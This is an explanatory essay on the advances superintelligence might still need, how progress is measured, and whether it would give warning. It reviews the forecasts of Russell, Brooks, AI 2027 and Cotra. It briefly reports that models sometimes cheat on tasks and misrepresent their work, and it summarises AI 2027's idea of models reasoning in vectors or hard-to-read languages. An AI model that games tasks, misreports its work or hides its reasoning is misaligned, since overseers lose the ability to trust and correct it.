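# The breakthroughs needed to reach superintelligence from current AI, and whether progress would give warning

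## What superintelligence, a breakthrough and a warning are

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than humans, including large organisations of human experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Speculation about it is roughly as old as the field of AI. The best-known treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Companies have since begun to plan for it, and many of the largest AI developers now aim to reach human-level AI in the coming decade.

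Forecasts of superintelligence depend on technical advances that nobody has yet made. Which advances are missing, how fast progress will be and whether it would give warning are separate questions. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a useful warning, although many people expect one, usually because progress so far has been gradual. It can still be too fast to respond to, happen out of sight inside a company, or produce evidence that competent people interpret in opposite ways.

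### AGI and superintelligence

Most accounts treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a milestone before superintelligence. An AGI is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set that level at the median person. They point out that today's models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI would be superhuman in many respects.

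Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence (the "ASI" of the title). A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A system must meet the bar in virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaGo, a program that excels only at the board game Go. A system that performs at expert level in every domain, but no higher, falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. They treat the whole range as a continuum without sharp lines, so no single test result would show that a system had become superintelligent.

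This definition leaves open how a system gets its results. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, this form does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence, as Pablo and Leo define it in *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

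The three forms of superintelligence have different requirements. Once one AGI exists, its owner can copy it and run the copies faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such copies, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would amount to superintelligence, even if every copy stayed at human level. But copying doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, so the quality form would need better systems.

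### How developers build current systems

The leading models of 2026 are large transformers, a type of neural network. The network has a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, and converts an input text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of mostly human-written text. At each position, the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so a probability of 25% incurs a penalty of 1.39 and 50% incurs 0.69. The network acquires grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, because they lower the penalty.

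Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores its attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to this sort of fast feedback. It suits verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check reliably and with little computation, such as a formal proof or code with tests. Pretraining used to take most of the computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages have started to overtake it.

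After training, the weights are fixed, so a deployed model does not learn lastingly from its users. New information stays in the context, the text the model is currently processing, and is lost with it unless software saves notes and feeds them back in later. Lasting improvement requires more training, and a large training run can take three months or more.

The amount of computation that goes into each answer can still vary. A reasoning model produces a long chain of intermediate steps before its final reply, and developers can also sample many replies and select among them. An agent is a model with tools, such as web search and a code interpreter, and a program that keeps calling the model until the job is done. Companies now run agents in teams. The agents in a team are often only superficially specialised, since they may be copies of one model with different instructions, and Genewein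 and colleagues attribute most of the gains from teams simply to agents working in parallel.

### Three kinds of advance

Developers can improve such a system by scaling it, with more computing power, more data or a larger network. They can also evolve the present method, changing parts of the recipe and keeping its core. Or they can replace the core, which is a paradigm shift. (Many forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.)

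For forecasting, a breakthrough is a new method that makes possible something that scaling up existing methods would not have achieved at realistic cost. By this definition, scaling alone is never a breakthrough, a paradigm shift always is, and an evolution can be, though most are not. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up.

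They report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach AGI without changes. However, they class most of the missing ingredients they list as evolutions, because a large research community already works on these with frontier-scale models. One example is continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as wholly new architectures or training procedures, and expect these to come when evolution reaches its limits. Their examples include analog computing and pretraining based on reinforcement learning. The distinction depends partly on popularity, so an idea could move from one category to the other just because more people took it up.

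The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, shows how hard these categories can be to apply. It replaced recurrent networks, which processed text one token at a time. A transformer relates every token in a passage to the others and can process them in parallel during training. Genewein and colleagues call it a breakthrough, and it also looks like a paradigm shift because it is a new architecture that replaced the old one. But neural networks and next-word prediction both predate the transformer and remained in use after it, so someone who considers the learning procedure the core of the method can fairly call it an evolution.

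It is also hard to separate the transformer's contribution from that of scale. Parallel processing made much larger training runs practical, and those runs showed what the design could do. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the general possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on algorithms that only emerge at new scales of training. In such cases, there may be no good way to divide the credit for a gain between the idea and the hardware, since neither would have produced it alone.

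Reasoning models, which became prominent in late 2024, divide opinion differently. Genewein and colleagues treat extra computation at answering time as an evolution rather than a paradigm shift, because the transformer and its pretraining stay. Chan and colleagues seem to lean the other way. They list "novel paradigms in AI" among software advances, and one of the two references they cite there is the one they later cite for models that learn from their own checked attempts. Both readings have some merit, because the architecture did not change but an important source of learning did, from human text to the outcomes of the model's own attempts. If reinforcement learning ever took over pretraining as well, that would be among Genewein and colleagues' own examples of a paradigm shift.

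Performance data will probably not settle whether an advance was a breakthrough. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or the result of larger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot be used to distinguish the two. They seem right, because whether something was a breakthrough depends on what more of the old method would have achieved, and a curve shows only what happened. A forecast is easier to assess if it names the ability that a new method must supply, whether or not it calls that method a breakthrough.

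### Two measures of progress

A model's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same ones, and then fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the completion time at which that probability is 50%.

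If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at thirty minutes. It therefore has an 80% chance of success on a thirty-minute task, which makes thirty minutes its 80% horizon, and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is thus an average over tasks, and the chance of success on many individual tasks is far from 50%.

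The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do by how long they take a human. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The human times are for someone like a new hire, who does not know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether they were done successfully, so a two-hour horizon does not imply that an agent can do two hours of a lawyer's work.

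Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't mean equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of long time horizons are very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

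A *capability index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Single benchmarks wear out: once every new model scores near 100%, the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this with a technique from educational testing, which allows comparison of students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach. The model behind the index is

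expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Capability of the AI model | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
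| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For the bottom right figure, the gap between capability and difficulty is 4.6. Multiplying that by 0.21 gives 0.97, which the formula converts to 72%. In practice Epoch AI works backwards from the scores, estimating every capability, difficulty and slope together.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores can also change as data come in. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at 166. When the index began, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, 16 points above GPT-5. If the estimate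 still held, GPT-6 Astra would have a time horizon of about 21 hours, past the 16 hours above which METR considered its task suite unreliable.

The systems behind these scores are strong but very uneven. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it and completes AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. Genewein and colleagues list results of AI runs that include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. METR asked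 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

### Four conditions for a warning

A warning has to meet four conditions: a signal exists, someone who can act sees it, they interpret it correctly, and they have enough time left to respond. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time.

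The signal might be a change in a trend's slope or a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. A discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend, could come without a signal. Gradual progress helps provide a signal, but it helps much less with the other conditions.

The signal is hard for outsiders to see because developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues note that much of the relevant data exists only inside these companies, and AI could take over a large part of AI research without outsiders knowing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but an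 evaluator cannot order a company to slow down. Governments that might do so had only the redacted version, unless they had access of their own.

Those who do see the evidence may disagree about it. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Public data can be ambiguous too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from capability scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones. Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading. A less reassuring explanation is that benchmarks and office work test different abilities, and that a model could speed up AI research a great deal while still doing ordinary tasks badly.

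Lead time is the interval between a usable signal and the event it warns of, and the response has to be finished within it. Measurement takes up some of that time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer to publish. Suppose a clear signal appears twelve months before the event. If evaluators take two months to measure and publish it, experts take four months to agree on what it means, and a legislature takes nine months to pass and enforce a rule, the rule arrives three months late. Chan and colleagues expect an AI-driven acceleration to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. This would shorten the legislature's nine months but not the time experts need to agree.

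## Which breakthroughs forecasts name, and which forecasts name none

Some forecasters of superintelligence name the advances it still needs, and readers can check these lists years later against the abilities AI systems have gained. Others extend a trend in computing power or test results to a date without saying what will keep the trend going. The lists rarely include dates, so it is hard to say which approach has done better overall.

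### Russell's four breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argued that several breakthroughs had to come before machines could have superhuman intelligence. He named four in an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*:

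- an understanding of language that is real and not just superficial
- control over its own thinking, so that a system spends its computation on what is useful
- cumulative learning, in which a system uses what it already knows to learn new things
- reasoning and planning over long time scales

He thought a breakthrough in planning was the most important. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor commands. People cope by planning at dozens of levels, from turning the steering wheel slightly to doing a week-long project to raising children. Machines mostly couldn't create such levels or move between them.

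Language came first, as Russell expected. In a conversation with the Carnegie Council (2020), he predicted that researchers would figure out language in the 2020s, much as they had figured out vision in the 2010s. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called the language models of the time brittle and often parrot-like, and thought it overly optimistic to expect that more data or computing power would be enough. He also predicted that the field would move from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns a whole task, to systems made of separate modules based on logic and probability. Deep learning would mainly connect those modules to raw perception. He acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. The decade he gave himself isn't over, but that move has not happened so far, and developers got most of the way to solving language by scaling up the method he doubted.

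It seems fairer to count Russell's item on "real" understanding of language as largely met than to leave it open, since misunderstanding sentences is no longer the main limit on today's models. A critic could still deny that their understanding is real, and Russell gave no test for it, so that dispute could go on forever.

Two of the other items are partly met. Reasoning models have some control over their own thinking. They check intermediate steps, abandon approaches that fail and usually spend longer on harder problems. On planning, Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is about the size of Russell's week-long project, although a translation is easier to plan than most projects because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do.

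Cumulative learning is still missing because a deployed model's weights stay fixed. Russell kept cumulative learning and long-range planning on his list when he restated it in 2022.

### Brooks's seven hard things

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a four-part essay on the same question in July 2018. In the first part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He compared it to the detection of gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first observed in 2015. The third part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, lists seven things that AI could hardly do at all:

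1. perceive the world as people do, for instance by seeing that an object is red in any light
2. manipulate objects with a dexterous hand
3. read a book, supplying the common sense that its author took for granted
4. diagnose and repair things
5. relate human and robot behaviour to maps
6. write or debug a computer program
7. bond with humans

Brooks thought maps looked closer than the rest. He placed programming about as far away as possible, "not even in the same galaxy". To show why, he replaced the meaningful names in a working one-line routine with single letters and asked two experienced colleagues what it did. One worked out that it reversed a list. Brooks then explained a short piece of code from a Macintosh text editor and guaranteed that no AI program could do the same.

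Brooks was most wrong about this item. Coding assistants now give such explanations routinely, and Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledges "real progress" in coding assistants but calls the field narrow. Calling it narrow understates its importance, because AI research is largely programming, and Brooks himself had argued that an AI could not improve itself by rewriting its code until it could understand that code.

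Progress in machine reading has also been much faster than Brooks expected. He was "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the requirements for an MIT degree for more than fifty years, and the degree's swimming test was only part of his reason. Eight years later, AI systems that can prove open conjectures would probably have little trouble with most of the mathematics coursework.

Brooks has been right about robots' physical abilities. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can do even one of the main tasks of elder care, such as helping someone out of bed. Suction grippers have improved a lot, but robot hands with fingers have made very slow progress. Superintelligence requires only cognitive ability, so it could arrive while robots still struggle to handle car keys.

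Lasting memory is more relevant. In 2018 Brooks expected that a laboratory would demonstrate, in 2023 or later, a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context. He now says he was too optimistic, and that language models would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating of the model itself. The lack of cumulative learning that Russell describes is much the same gap. The two come from different parts of the field and disagree about a lot, so their agreement here is some evidence that the gap is real.

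The essay's last part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, sets four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Brooks deliberately attached no tests to them. He wanted people to judge a system's general competence after long experience with it, because a machine can pass an exam without having the broader ability that a human would need to pass. He has a point, but the lack of tests makes it hard to tell whether a system has met the goals.

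### The two breakthroughs of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. It names two breakthroughs and puts both in March 2027. One lets a model reason in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of written words. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers give a model extra time and resources to produce better answers, train a new model to produce similar answers with less of both, and repeat. Versions of this already worked on mathematics and code, so the new part is extending it to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

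The scenario hedges both its dates and its methods. If reasoning in vectors doesn't prove worthwhile, models might think in artificial languages that people find hard to read, and the story would work equally well. Or they might go on thinking in mostly honest English, which would make the story more hopeful. In January 2027, OpenBrain starts updating its model's weights every day, so that the model never really finishes learning. This partly provides the cumulative learning Russell asked for, but the scenario treats it as a continuation of existing practice.

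*AI 2027* bases its date mostly on the growth of time horizons, adjusted for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, and little on the two breakthroughs it names. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The two breakthroughs are plausible ways to keep the trend going, but other advances could do so if they failed.

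Their later notes fit this reading, since all three concern dates and leave the two breakthroughs unchanged. In July 2025 they wrote that updates to their model had pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In December they added that Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the scenario came out.

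### Forecasts that rely on trends

In her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to guess how much computation the training would take. Her lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 per second for a billion seconds (32 years). Her highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra assigned probabilities to these two estimates and several in between, then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

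Cotra's report names no breakthrough and treats algorithmic progress as a smooth decline in the computation required. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twenty times the report's lowest anchor, the computation in a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so this barely counts against her. A larger problem is the width of the range, which would take 17 years to cross at tenfold growth a year.

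Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of tenfold a year for effective compute. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. One of the newer estimates they cite puts the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year, which would double the overall rate and make effective compute after five years 32 times what it would be under the original estimate.

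When accused of ignoring breakthroughs, people who extend such trends usually reply that the trends already include past breakthroughs, so extending them assumes only that new ones will arrive about as often. Someone who measured algorithmic efficiency in 2012 and assumed steady improvement would have been roughly right about the next decade, even though nobody could yet have described the transformer, which was part of that improvement. The same reasoning applies to time horizons, whose growth since 2019 includes the arrival of reasoning models.

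Extrapolating the trend works well when progress consists of many small advances. If modest improvements arrive at random, at an average of forty per decade, there will be about twenty in five years, give or take four or five, so the total is fairly predictable. If progress instead depends on large breakthroughs that arrive at an average of two per decade, also at random, the chance of getting none in the next five years is 37%. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to small changes, which supports extrapolating the trend, but small changes may not supply an ability that no system has yet.

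Algorithmic efficiency measures the computation needed to reach a *fixed* level of performance, such as the score of a famous 2012 image classifier. The trend shows how quickly the computation needed for known abilities is falling. Using it to forecast new abilities requires a separate assumption about how ability grows, and Genewein and colleagues say that ability might grow linearly with time, exponentially, or anything in between.

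Brooks programmed a two-fingered robot gripper at Stanford in 1977, and forty years later his own company sold one with essentially the same mechanical design. If computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, it grew about eleven-million-fold over that period. A forecaster who had used computing power to predict progress in robotics would have been badly wrong, because a lack of computing power wasn't what held robot hands back.

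The inputs also have to keep growing. Without rising investment, the 11.25 falls to 4.5. Trends in AI have depended on growing budgets, which cannot multiply indefinitely, and on a research workforce that grew with them. When that growth slows, the rate of past breakthroughs will no longer be a guide to how often to expect new ones, unless AI systems take over the research.

Russell rejects this whole way of forecasting. In an interview with Aventine, he called it "nonsense" to extrapolate machine speeds to the year when computers outpower the human race, because it took new algorithms to make the extra power usable. His objection is strong against forecasts based on hardware alone. It is weaker against those based on effective compute, which also counts algorithms, and weaker still against those based on time horizons, which measure what systems can do.

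### Google DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues take a middle course. They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence:

- *scaling*, which gives AGI systems more computing power
- *paradigm shifts*, which change the basic way developers build or train them
- *collectives*, in which superintelligence emerges from large numbers of cooperating agents
- *recursive improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors

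Several pathways could operate at once. All four start from AGI, so they don't show how to reach it.

The scheme contains few specific predictions. Scaling needs no new idea in principle, and collectives may need only better organisation. In recursive improvement, AI systems would find whatever is missing. Only the second pathway depends by definition on a fundamentally new method, and Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. They list candidates but do not say which will succeed or when. The scheme still shows where a surprise could come from. Someone who monitors only the largest training runs could miss progress on the other three pathways.

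### Can anyone name a breakthrough in advance?

There is a philosophical argument that the task is impossible. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, and Alasdair MacIntyre gave a well-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Imagine someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to say what a wheel is, and has thereby invented it. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

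1. To predict a particular breakthrough, a forecaster has to describe it.
2. A breakthrough is a new idea, and to describe an idea fully is to have it.
3. Whoever has the idea has made the breakthrough, so it no longer lies in the future.
4. Therefore nobody can predict a particular breakthrough.

The argument's first two premises use "describe" in different senses. A forecaster can describe what a breakthrough would do without knowing how it would work. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted "something that lets one person move a load that now takes ten", which would have been informative without amounting to inventing the wheel. Russell and Brooks likewise named missing abilities when they asked for cumulative learning and lasting memory, but the argument applies only to the methods that supply such abilities.

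The third premise is doubtful too, at least in engineering, where an idea often exists for years before anyone makes it practical. *AI 2027* cites a 2024 paper from Meta that had already implemented reasoning in vectors. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that leading companies weren't using the method because it made training less efficient for a small gain. They predicted that this trade-off would change.

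On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone was already working on it and had published papers. He didn't name the method. Large language models fitted the description in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in 2017, but Brooks admits he had no idea that it would be language models. He has since predicted that researchers will explore many replacements for today's artificial neurons but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036.

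Russell's record supports the same conclusion, since he named the right abilities but favored the wrong methods. In the getAbstract interview, he suggested that the next big wave might be probabilistic programming, a way of writing models that reason about uncertainty. Even a good list of abilities can get their order wrong, as Brooks's did with maps and programming. It can also omit an ability that nobody has noticed is missing.

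Timing is even harder to forecast. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. Russell, who quotes him, thought in 2022 that this was still true.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite example of an unpredictable breakthrough comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. According to Russell, the problem of getting power from atoms went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

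The dates are consistent, since an evening speech on the 11th would have been in the paper on the 12th. The day of the walk is less certain than the day of the speech, because the story comes from Szilard's later recollections. But "essentially solved" is an overstatement, because a chain reaction needs an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and in 1933 Szilard didn't know of one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk.

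Part of Szilard's insight was a description of the element he needed, years before anyone knew which element it was. Physicists who shared his idea therefore knew what to look for, and when news of fission came, several groups checked within months whether it released extra neutrons. The case supports Russell's main point, that confident claims of impossibility can be wrong. It also suggests that a breakthrough gives years of notice. AI might give less, because a company can try a new training method on computers it already owns, without first obtaining a material such as uranium.

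### What researchers say about present methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question behind this figure was about a method, not a date, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. Russell wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level AI this century. Someone can hold both views if they expect new ideas to arrive in time. The question's wording also doesn't separate those who think a completely new paradigm is needed from those who think the present one needs a few additions, such as lasting memory. The survey is older than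 GPT-5, so it is weak evidence of how researchers judge the systems of late 2026.

The table lists each forecast's claims and their status in late 2026. The status judgements can only be rough, especially where a forecast included no test for an ability.

| Forecast | Named advance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Real understanding of language | Largely met, though critics dispute "real" |
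| | Control over its own thinking | Partly met by reasoning models |
| | Cumulative learning | Missing in deployed models |
| | Planning over long time scales | Partly met, mainly in software |
| Brooks, 2018 | Perception | Partly met; models still make visual mistakes that people don't |
| | Manipulation | Missing |
| | Reading a book | Largely met |
| | Diagnosis and repair | Met for much software, missing for houses |
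| | Relating behaviour to maps | Partly met, for example by robotaxis |
| | Writing and debugging programs | Largely met |
| | Bonding with humans | Unclear, for lack of an agreed test |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Reasoning in vectors | Not due until March 2027; researchers had a working version in 2024 |
| | Iterated distillation and amplification beyond checkable tasks | Not due until March 2027; established for mathematics and code |
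| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | None | Training runs have passed the lowest anchor; the highest is far off |
| Extrapolated time horizons | None | Horizons have grown, but the longest are hard to measure |
| Growth in effective compute | None | Still growing; what it will buy in new abilities is uncertain |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Four pathways, with no specific paradigm shift predicted | Too early to judge, since all four start from AGI |

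## The case that no new idea is needed

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)" and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He did not list a new idea among the requirements. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this forecast in *Broad Timelines* as a prominent example of a short timeline.

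Proponents argue that models have improved predictably with computing power across many orders of magnitude, and that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and could keep growing for the rest of the decade. They expect refinements of current methods to fix the remaining weaknesses, which have shrunk with each generation. They add that even if individual systems stalled near human level, their owners could run millions of fast copies and organise them into a collective that outperforms any human institution. Scaling would then only have to produce an AGI for superintelligence to follow.

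The position also has some support from theory. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. But Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict text approximates AIXI's predictor, and does so better with scale, while agent software and reinforcement learning add a rough version of its planner. If so, the present recipe may have no fundamental gap. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains. A method that approaches AIXI in the limit could therefore need an impractical amount of computing power long before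 it gets close.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates a model's loss, its average penalty per token in pretraining, to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−0.05)

where C is the computation used in training and L₀ is the loss of a reference model that used C₀. Ord put the same relation into words in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours: halving the error takes a million times as much computation. Ten times as much multiplies the loss by 0.89. If the reference loss is 2.0, it falls to 1.78, and the probability that the model typically gives the correct token rises from 13.5% to 16.8%. The formula can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Later versions add a constant below which the loss cannot fall.

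Developers fit scaling laws to small training runs, then use them to predict the loss of large ones and to decide how to split a training budget between a larger network and more text. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little text for their size.

The law doesn't predict particular abilities. Most tokens in a text are easy to guess, so the average can barely move while a model gets much better at the few tokens on which a proof depends. Nor does the curve show whether an ability that is absent from the training text will ever appear. (Some apparent jumps in ability with scale may come from how researchers score the tests.)

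Ord considers a million-fold increase in compute for each halving of loss a poor return. The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful, and test results somewhat support this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Progress shows no sign of slowing, but the faster rate coincided with a change in training method. Someone who counts reasoning models as a breakthrough can take the same numbers as evidence that scaling alone is slow.

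The newer kinds of scaling also have drawbacks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises essays in which Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, and that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more computation for every answer. A developer pays for training once, but pays for this extra computation each time the model answers.

### Search problems

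In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Search is one of his main examples. If intelligence is largely search, more computation should produce more intelligence.

Yet brute-force search hardly benefits from more computation. Suppose a planner must make a series of yes-or-no choices that all affect one another. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so a computer 100,000 times as powerful can search exhaustively through only about 17 more choices. Many scheduling and design problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Genewein and colleagues concede that brute force fails in nearly all realistic domains, even chess, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly.

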